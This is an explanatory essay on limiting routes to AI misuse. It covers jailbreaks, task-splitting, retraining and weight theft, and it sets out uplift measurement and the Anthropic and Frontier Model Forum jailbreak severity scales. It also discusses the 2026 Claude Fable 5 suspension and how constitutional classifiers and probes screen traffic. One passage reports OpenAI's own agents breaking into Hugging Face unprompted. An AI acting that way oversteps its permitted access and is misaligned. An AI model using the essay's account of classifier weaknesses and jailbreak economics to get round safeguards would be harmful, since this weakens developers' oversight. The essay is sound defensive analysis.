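# Limiting the effective routes to harmful use of a capable AI system

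## What a route to harmful use is, and why some stay open

General-purpose AI systems are programs that write text and computer code, answer technical questions and operate other software, in almost any field. Most people use them for work and study, but a few use them for fraud, hacking or worse. The companies that develop the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, try to prevent this misuse. They do not fully succeed, and nobody yet knows how to. One response is to accept that some ways of misusing a system will remain, and to try to make them hardly worth using.

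A route is a way in which a person with a harmful aim can turn an AI system's abilities into progress towards that aim. It need not involve typing an obviously bad request. A person bent on harm has these options:

- Asking openly. An extortionist asks a chatbot to write ransomware, and it does.
- Using a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a system so that its protections fail. The chatbot turns down the extortionist's plain request and then complies with a disguised one.
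- Splitting the task into parts. A car thief asks in one conversation how an ignition switch works and in another about its wiring, and mentions theft in neither.
- Retraining the model. Someone trains a model on further examples of their own choosing until it no longer refuses to write scam letters.
- Stealing the weights, the numerical parameters that hold what a model has learnt. Intruders copy them from the developer's servers and run the model on their own machines.
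- Switching to another model. A fraudster whom one company's chatbot turns away goes to a competitor's.
- Using no AI at all. A textbook, a search engine or a knowledgeable accomplice may do.

Developers respond with safeguards, meaning any measures that make a system harder to misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry consortium, covers measures that remove abilities from a model, train it to decline requests, detect harmful use as it happens, or govern who may use what. Classifiers do much of the detecting. These are smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it.

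Most of this applies only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer no longer has that control.

### The aim, stated exactly

Switching to another model and using no AI differ from everything else on the list, because they bypass the developer's system and no safeguard on that system can touch them. They make up the baseline: what an attacker could achieve without the system in question, using other tools, other AI models or none. Call that *b*, and let *u(r)* stand for how far a route *r* through the system takes the same attacker towards the same harm. The capability gain from the route, often called uplift, is then *u(r) − b*. (Estimating either quantity takes experiments, usually with people.)

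Full prevention would mean that no route through the system stays open. The weaker aim, confinement, concerns the residual routes, those that stay open after the safeguards are in place. It requires that for every residual route

*u(r) − b ≤ ε*

where *ε* is some small amount of help that the developer is prepared to tolerate.

Every route has to be limited because attackers choose which one to use, so the risk depends on the largest gain any route offers, not on the average. Making jailbreaks nearly useless achieves little if someone can still steal the model's weights. The gain also depends on the attacker. A trained virologist can already do far more without the system than a novice can, so an answer that is worthless to the virologist can be valuable to the novice.

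Under this definition, the gain shrinks when the route gets worse, but also when the baseline gets better, for instance because a competitor has released an equally capable system. In the second case, the developer meets its aim but the world is no safer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for open-weight models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science with contributions from over 100 experts. One proposal is to judge such models by "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They point out that many small additions can still add up to a large one.

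### Dual use, and the price of blocking everything

The main reason to settle for the weaker aim is dual use, which means that the same knowledge or task can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is one of the clearest examples. The maintainer of a database program gives a model some of its code and asks whether it contains a flaw that an attacker could use. A criminal submits the same code, which is public, and asks the same question. The correct answer is the same for both, but the maintainer uses it to write a repair, while the criminal uses it to write an attack on everyone who hasn't yet installed that repair. A classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish between them.

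If the developer blocks all such requests, defenders lose a tool that demonstrably works. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that helped identify a critical flaw in a widely deployed database engine. They also describe a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. Attackers lose less from a total block, since they can switch to a capable open-weight model and run it offline, where nobody can monitor them.

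If the developer instead blocks nothing, anyone with access can use its models for attacks. In November 2025, according to the same assessment, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. This is one company's account of a single case, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim that AI has made cyberattacks more severe overall. They consider that uncertain, because better detection could also explain part of the observed rise. Even so, a developer should not give everyone an ability that can do most of the work of a break-in.

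Tuning a classifier more finely helps only to a point. The Frontier Model Forum describes a trade-off in which detectors that miss few harmful requests tend to refuse many harmless ones. In biology, the same difficulty also arises earlier, in the choice of training data. Data about pathogens lets a model assist with vaccine research but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen, and removing all of it would make the model much less useful for legitimate science.

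Confinement allows options between the extremes. A developer can pass a doubtful request to a less capable model (fallback), or reserve the full ability for users whose identity and purpose it has checked (trusted access). Either way, some help still reaches people who would misuse it, and the developer is betting that this help is little more than they could have found elsewhere.

### Two aims that are easy to confuse with this one

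Companies also train models to avoid insults, slurs and crude jokes. Anyone can write an insult unaided, so a model adds almost no capability, and a company's reasons for wanting a civil product must come almost entirely from something other than confinement.

The November 2025 interim update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites emerging evidence that removing harmful material from training data works better against complex behaviour, such as helping to build a weapon, than against simple behaviour, such as producing offensive text. One plausible reason is that building a weapon takes many correct steps, while offensive text can be a single sentence.

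Harms that fall outside confinement can still be serious. A single sexual image of a real person, made without their consent, does serious harm without any further step. Modified open-weight image generators are easy to get, and according to the same update they have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A closed system that produced such images might therefore add little to what offenders can already do, but it would still be indefensible for its developer to allow it. Confinement suits harms that take a long project to bring about, where a poor answer leaves the attacker unable to continue, but developers need a flat prohibition when the output itself is the harm.

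The other aim concerns models that do damage of their own accord. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, where a person intends the harm, from malfunctions, where nobody does. Both concerns arose at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and at about the same time Astra, a model it was developing, showed signs of very strong hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats these as separate developments, and Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reported the company's statement that Astra had no part in the break-in.

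Some safeguards work against both misuse by people and unprompted misbehavior by the model. A monitor that detects an intrusion in progress, for example, is useful whether a person or the model started it. The reasoning behind confinement applies less well to unprompted misbehavior, because it assumes a person who compares routes and gives up or goes elsewhere when the effective ones are closed. When a model misbehaves unprompted, there is no such person, and so no baseline of what that person could have done without the model.

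### From refusal to layered safeguards

The first safeguard against harmful use was training models to refuse. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model has broad abilities and no tendency to withhold them. Developers then write examples of good responses, including polite refusals of dangerous requests, and train the model to imitate them. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

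Training a model to refuse harmful requests works well enough for ordinary use, but the Frontier Model Forum explains that it changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities intact. Jailbreaks and retraining are routes to harmful use because the attacker only has to overcome a learnt habit of refusing. Sometimes a few dozen harmful examples are enough to undo that habit. Developers who patch each new jailbreak as it appears end up with the opposite problem, a model so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions.

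Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under a standard that relied on training them to refuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, and on defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. That month it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, designed to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the purpose was to make the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm and their weights harder to steal. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter protection, but applied it because the company could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold.

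OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for users. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards for the first time, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that year after an early-warning test for chemical and biological risk. Bengio and colleagues note that the measures developers added in 2025 included filters on models' inputs and outputs.

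Cyber abilities have since moved up a level in OpenAI's risk framework. "High" covers abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that could open unprecedented ones. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September it had placed Astra at that level, the first of its models to be placed there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

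The classification is OpenAI's own, but the wording of the two levels bears directly on confinement. At High, a route through the model helps an attacker get further with methods that already exist. At Critical, it may enable harm that is impossible at the baseline, and then even a partly working residual route could exceed any tolerable *ε*.

### What safeguards can and cannot do

In their 2026 assessment, Bengio and colleagues are fairly positive about several individual measures. They rate content filters as very effective at reducing misuse and accidental harm, though some attacks still get through. Filtering the training data can prevent a model from developing certain abilities, more reliably for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour. Monitoring lets a developer cut off malicious users.

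They also favour defence in depth, the practice of stacking safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets through. Attackers try to make the failures coincide, so the true figure will be higher.

Developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from carrying out even well-known and overtly harmful actions. Users sometimes get harmful help by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. One reason is that developers collect attacks that work and train the model to resist them. This requires having seen an attack of that kind, and attackers keep inventing new kinds. Open-weight models are harder to protect because their safeguards are easier to remove, nobody monitors their use, and developers cannot recall copies after release.

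One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put the success rate of prompt injection (inputs built to get around a model's safeguards) at about half when the attacker has ten tries, a rate that had been falling slightly. Those figures come from developers' own reports on models released up to mid-2025, and newer models may well do better. When the 2026 assessment came out, Bengio argued in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the ability of language models to aid hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

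These numbers are incomplete as a measure of confinement. A success in the collection of 60,000 means that a model broke its developer's rules on acceptable behaviour, and the total does not distinguish a sentence of vague advice from a plan that works.

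## How to tell whether a route is effective

A count of successful attacks leaves out what an attacker cares about, which is whether any of them beats the alternatives. An attacker will take the best route they know of, so the capability gain of a whole system is the gain from its best open route:

*G* = max *u(r)* − *b*

The baseline *b* is the best of the outside options. If the result is negative, the attacker ignores the system and the gain is zero.

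Suppose three open routes would get the same attacker 5, 4 and 3 successful break-ins, and the best outside option would get 2. The gain is 5 − 2 = 3. If the developer closes the routes worth 4 and 3, the gain is still 3, because the attacker would use the route worth 5 anyway. If it closes the route worth 5 instead, the attacker moves to the route worth 4 and the gain falls to 2. So a developer could fix hundreds of jailbreaks without reducing the gain if the best one still works.

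Real attackers don't know every route, and someone who has never heard of the best may well have to use a worse one. Fixing the lesser routes also helps later, once the best one is closed. But a developer can't assume that attackers won't know the best route, especially when they share techniques.

### An invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, an attacker has 1,000 hours to break into company networks. Each intrusion takes 200 hours with an unguarded version of the most capable system, 400 with a weaker model that anyone can use, and all 1,000 without AI. The developer guards its system, but a jailbreak exists. Finding it takes 500 hours, and each intrusion then takes 220 hours instead of 200 because using the jailbreak slows the work.

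| Route | Hours to find | Hours per intrusion | Intrusions in 1,000 hours | Intrusions in 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded system | 0 | 200 | 5 | 25 |
| Jailbreak | 500 | 220 | 2.3 | 20.5 |
| Jailbreak, easier to find | 300 | 220 | 3.2 | 21.4 |
| Weaker public model | 0 | 400 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| No AI | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |

With 1,000 hours, the attacker achieves more intrusions with the weaker model (2.5) than with the jailbreak (2.3). The jailbreak works and would count as a success in any tally of attacks, but its capability gain is zero. If finding it takes only 300 of those hours, the jailbreak yields 3.2 intrusions, a gain of 0.7 over the weaker model.

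If the attacker has 5,000 hours and the search again takes 500, the jailbreak yields 20.5 intrusions, compared with 12.5 from the weaker model. The safeguard that fully confined the small attacker leaves the large one with a gain of 8 intrusions, compared with a gain of 12.5 from an unguarded system. An attacker breaks even with about 1,111 hours, when the total time saved on intrusions equals the time spent on the search.

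The time needed to find a jailbreak limits small attackers more than large ones. This is a problem because the attackers with the most hours are often the ones a developer worries about most. The developer can respond by making the jailbroken system worse to work with. If each intrusion then takes 400 hours or more, the jailbreak isn't worthwhile however much time the attacker has. The developer can also make the attacker find new jailbreaks repeatedly. If the developer notices and repairs each jailbreak after 1,000 hours, and the attacker has to spend another 500 hours finding a new one, then 5,000 hours yield only 11.4 intrusions and the weaker model is again the better choice for the attacker.

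The result also depends on nobody sharing the jailbreak. If someone posts it on a forum, attackers no longer have to search for it, and even the 1,000-hour attacker gets 4.5 intrusions. Researchers have begun to price this search for real models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

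### Rating a single jailbreak

Developers usually start with a report that someone has found a jailbreak. They must decide how urgently to respond, and they rarely know how many hours the attacker spent. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for this decision called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, and the company calls it an early draft.

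Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 goes to a jailbreak that produces work at the level of a domain expert, or greatly speeds up people who are already experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
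- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

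The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve skill, but capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that takes great skill at prompting might produce expert-level attacks, while one that works for anyone might produce nothing an expert would want. Unreliable output also lowers capability gain. If a technique produces fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs the expertise the model was meant to replace in order to identify those three.

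Adding up scores can understate the danger of a jailbreak that is extreme in one respect. A technique that works on one program and took months to find would score low on breadth and discoverability, even if it exposed an unknown flaw in very widely used software. Anthropic therefore lets reviewers raise the provisional level but never lower it. They may raise it when a single output is severe enough by itself, when no fix is available in the near term, or when the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with others.

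To show how the baseline enters, Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a very common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found it that month, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could. Anthropic works through two versions of this case, and both rate as more severe than a third in which a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. By now every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three cases. (Defenders have also had years to repair it, so finding it today is worth less to an attacker for a reason unrelated to scanners.)

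Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what its classifiers block. They are meant to stop Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026, from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, and to be more lenient about those that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic prohibits help with ransomware and similar tools regardless of capability gain, because it considers them far more useful to attackers than to defenders.

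Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, meant as a common standard across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. The new framework also has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Severity and likelihood combine to give a rating from low to critical.

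According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum treats capability gain as the most important component, which acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. A score of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic would usually score 0, because black-market services already sell such attacks, but it could score higher if the resulting attack were better than the ones for sale. The Forum stresses that developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores 0 through their ordinary policies rather than ignore it.

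A 3, the top score on the Forum's scale, means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. Anthropic's top score instead depends on what the output would do for an expert. Because the Forum's scale runs from the baseline to the unguarded system, the score is roughly the fraction of the possible gain that the jailbreak recovers. In the invented example, that fraction was zero for the attacker with 1,000 hours and 64% for the one with 5,000. The fraction is more useful for judging a safeguard than for judging danger, since recovering all of a modest gain may matter less than recovering a third of an enormous one.

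On the other components, a jailbreak gets a 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, and a 3 for deployment if a novice can use it to run an automated attack with little effort. It gets a 0 for discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. The framework is at version 1.0, and Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until then.

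### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Both scales came after a dispute in which there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic had built two products on one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Days after Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

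The report reached the US government, which on 12 June 2026 ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

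Anthropic's main defence was that the technique gave little capability gain. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The company had reviewed a demonstration, found that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and reported that other public models could discover them without any bypass. After two more weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it named three less capable models that could identify the same vulnerabilities: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

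Outside experts largely sided with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who had helped renegotiate the international rules on exporting security software. According to Peak of Trending's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026), she concluded that no jailbreak had occurred and that the technique "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Goniomma's *Banned for fixing bugs* (2026) reports that more than 100 security specialists, including Alex Stamos and Jon Callas, signed an open letter calling the order dangerous and noting that other models reproduce the same results. Both accounts are second-hand, from a blog and a news digest.

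Moussouris and Anthropic were making different claims. One is that no jailbreak occurred, which would mean the safeguards worked and the model was helping with ordinary maintenance. The other is that weaker models can do the same work, which would mean that even if a jailbreak did occur, the safeguards' failure was harmless. The exploit code makes the first claim harder to accept, because Anthropic's rules count writing exploits among the high-risk uses that its classifiers should block. The capability-gain argument doesn't depend on the first claim, which is a large part of its appeal.

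The gain from a technique depends on the most it could achieve, which Anthropic's comparison doesn't establish. The company tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and those show only a minimum. If the same request also works on code containing flaws that only Fable 5 can find, then three weaker models matching it on easy flaws proves little. A better test would use software with flaws the weaker models are known to miss, and check whether the technique gets Fable 5 to reveal them or the classifiers block it. This is why Anthropic's scale has a separate axis for breadth.

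Anthropic also wrote the severity scale, which it published after the dispute. On that scale, a jailbreak that finds only what other models can find is rated CJS-0. The logic of comparing routes is sound regardless of who wrote the scale, but because Anthropic wrote it, someone other than the developer should do the scoring. The government did not set a good example of outside review either. By Anthropic's account, the government gave no details of the security concern in its letter and offered only verbal evidence.

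CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued while the suspension was still in force that jailbreaks will keep happening and that the government needs a standing process to collect reports of them, assess their severity and respond accordingly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who find a jailbreak don't even have a safe and reliable way to tell the company concerned. Anthropic had announced a reporting programme in July 2026, shortly before their article appeared, but it accepts only reports of suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unlock help with hacking.

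According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the terms of Fable 5's return were that Anthropic would look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, and the Commerce Department's own AI lab tested a new safety filter. These terms did not show whether the technique had offered any gain.

### Measuring gain in people

Researchers can compare how well models find software flaws fairly easily by running them on the same code, because the work happens entirely on a computer. In biology, the result also depends on the person doing the lab work, who can contaminate a dish of cells even when the model's instructions are flawless. To learn what a model adds there, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare how far each group gets.

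*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial run between June and August 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. Participants were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The investigators registered their analysis plan in advance and did not know who was in which group. Because assignment was random, the difference in results between the groups estimates *u(r) − b* directly.

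The main measure was how many people completed the core of the workflow. Four people (5.2%) did so in the group with language models and five (6.6%) in the group without, a difference well within chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but the difference on any single task was too small to rule out chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish.

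Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and the models made no visible difference. At a completion rate that low, a trial of this size would more likely than not miss even a doubling, so the result doesn't show that AI gives novices no help in the laboratory. The pooled estimate is consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to more than twice the success. The result is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn an untrained person into a competent virologist over a summer.

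The most obvious limit is that the trial tested older models. Developers had already released more capable ones by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and Fable 5 followed four months later. People may also have become better at using the models. A trial like this takes months to run and longer to analyse, so its result will always apply to models that the leading developers have since replaced. This is a serious weakness if a developer wants to know whether a model it is about to release is safe, and there is no obvious way to fix it. Tests on a computer are faster, but a model can score well on written questions about biology and still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work.

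The trial also measured less than a developer needs to know. Its participants were novices, so it didn't measure how much a trained biologist would gain. Its control group used the internet without language models, whereas a real attacker whom one developer turns away can use another developer's model. In the invented example, the unguarded system enables 4 more intrusions than working without AI, but only 2.5 more than the weaker public model. To measure the gain over a weaker model in a laboratory, researchers would need a third group with access to such a model, and many more participants, because the difference would be smaller.

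### When the baseline keeps rising

The most serious objection to capability gain as a standard is that many small gains can add up to a large one. Bengio and colleagues raised this objection about open-weight models, but it applies to closed models too, because each release raises the baseline for the next, and each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what others already offer.

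In the example, the weaker public model takes 400 hours per intrusion. Suppose developers take turns releasing models that each need 10% fewer hours than the last. The first adds about 0.3 intrusions per 1,000 hours, and the seventh adds about 0.5. If the tolerable amount *ε* is 0.6, all seven releases pass. After the seventh, an intrusion takes 191 hours, and anyone can do slightly more damage than with the unguarded system that everybody agreed was too dangerous to release.

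The industry knows that small increases in risk can add up unnoticed when the baseline moves with each new model. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep" and describes a worse version, in which one irresponsible company releases a dangerous model and shifts the baseline for everyone. The obvious remedy is to measure every model against a fixed date, so that the small increases are counted together and someone has to account for the total. When the Forum surveyed its members in June 2025, Anthropic used 2023 as the baseline for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account.

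But a fixed baseline is a poor guide to what a developer should block. Finding Log4Shell is an alarming ability by the standards of 2021, yet blocking it today would inconvenience only the people who maintain old software. The Forum also warns that a developer who holds to a fixed standard while others don't may fall behind without making anyone safer, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

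Most of the companies had therefore settled on some comparison with existing conditions. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each asked, in somewhat different terms, what a model adds to the tools already available. Google said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and that some safeguards lose much of their social value if only one company applies them. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival had verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm rigorously that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than its competitors. Anthropic had a similar clause for safeguards, in which it also promised to push for regulation.

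The condition about staying more protective matters more than it may seem to. Two companies that both follow such a rule can't drag each other down, because each may lower its protections only after the other has. A company without the rule has to go first. This answers the charge that every company will use the others as an excuse, but it doesn't protect against a single reckless company, since all the others may then drop to a level just above it. The rule also depends on each company judging its own case honestly, despite commercial pressure to reach a convenient answer.

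Another reply is to count toward the baseline only what attackers can be sure of keeping. Open-weight models stay available for good, whereas a competitor may withdraw its hosted model or add safeguards to it. Under this rule, the baseline would rise more slowly, and no company could excuse its own release by citing another's temporary lapse. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones, the developer of the leading system would nearly always have to account for some gain in capability over the baseline. In the Fable 5 dispute, the rule would have given Kimi K2.7 much more weight than Opus 4.8, since Anthropic itself could have restricted Opus 4.8.

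None of these replies fully meets the objection, and it's doubtful that any rule for a single company could. Capability gain is the right measure for deciding which route to close next, because that decision depends on the attacker's present alternatives, but it can't show whether the world has become too dangerous. A developer that reports only its own small addition leaves that second question unanswered. Reporting the gain over both today's alternatives and those of a fixed year would at least show how much the baseline has risen. The Forum suggests that developers keep their standards at least as strict as the current industry level and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what that level is. This would help stop standards from falling, but it would not stop the baseline from rising as models improve.

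## Sending risky requests to a weaker model

After a developer decides which abilities would give attackers a real gain, it has to find the requests that use those abilities, among millions that don't, and decide how to handle them. On its most capable public models, Anthropic uses classifiers to identify these requests and a less capable model to answer them. How well this limits attackers depends on how accurate the classifiers are and how much weaker the second model is at the tasks attackers care about.

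### From written rules to a working classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic built its first classifiers of this kind. They began with a constitution, a list of plain-English rules for which kinds of content to block and which to allow. The version for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. Without the list of harmless content, the classifier blocks far too much.

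A language model with no refusal training then writes requests covering both lists and answers to them, and another model removes any answers that are refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. They also have a model invent further attacks and add ordinary harmless questions collected from contractors. Because each generated example starts from a rule, it already has a label. When a new threat appears, the researchers can edit the rules and generate new examples.

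They used this material to train two classifiers, both of them adapted language models. One checks the request. The other follows the answer as the model writes it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates

*P*(whole answer is harmful | tokens 1 to *k*)

If the estimate rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer immediately, because users read answers as they appear. Judging unfinished answers complicates training, since each label applies to a whole answer and the opening sentences of a harmful answer may be harmless. A single high estimate also ends the answer permanently. As training proceeds, the researchers therefore shift from grading every estimate separately to grading the highest estimate so far.

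A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones (false positives). Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test set while staying within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on a collection of real multi-turn conversations by at most half a percentage point.

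Anthropic's prototype had no such restraint and refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chat service. For the next version, the researchers lengthened the harmless list, varied the training examples more, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. That version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, measured on 5,000 conversations, and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The low refusal rate has to be read alongside the scope of the rules, which covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules, which also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

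### The 2026 redesign

When requests and answers are checked separately, each can look harmless even if the combination is harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute than the pair.

To reduce the cost, they split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better, more expensive classifier, which makes the decision. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there uses only a little more of the developer's computing and doesn't affect the user.

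Replacing the first stage with a linear probe saved the most computation. As a language model writes, it produces many internal numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

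In the final system, the probe screens all traffic. If its score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated traffic got through.

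| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, the first a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims an 87% drop in refusals by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. That comparison is too generous, because the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of it, so the redesign reduced refusals by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage version without a probe. The saving in computing is much more impressive. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 adds about 1% to computing costs, which gives a company little financial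 reason to leave some of its traffic unchecked.

### How Claude Fable 5 handles a flagged request

Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a classifier for weapons questions can stay out of most users' way. Hacking is harder to fence off, because so much ordinary programming looks like it. For Fable 5, Anthropic divided requests related to cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
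|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, moving stolen data off a victim's machines, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block until there are better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
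| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing repairs, analysing logs and malware | Allow |

Defenders regularly do some of the things in the top row, such as evading detection software to test it, but Anthropic prohibits them anyway. In the second row, an authorised tester differs from a burglar in who they are and whose permission they have.

Exploits and flaws are in different rows because they help different people. A report of a flaw lets the maintainer repair it, and Anthropic, like most of the security profession, holds that defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or from the repair itself, but a model that wrote the exploit automatically would save them that work.

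Blocking a large share of the third row creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin, made up of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. If rewording a request shifts the classifier's judgement only slightly, the attacker gets an answer to a request within the margin, which is probably of little use for an attack. Anthropic considers the technique behind the June 2026 suspension a weak jailbreak, but still trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

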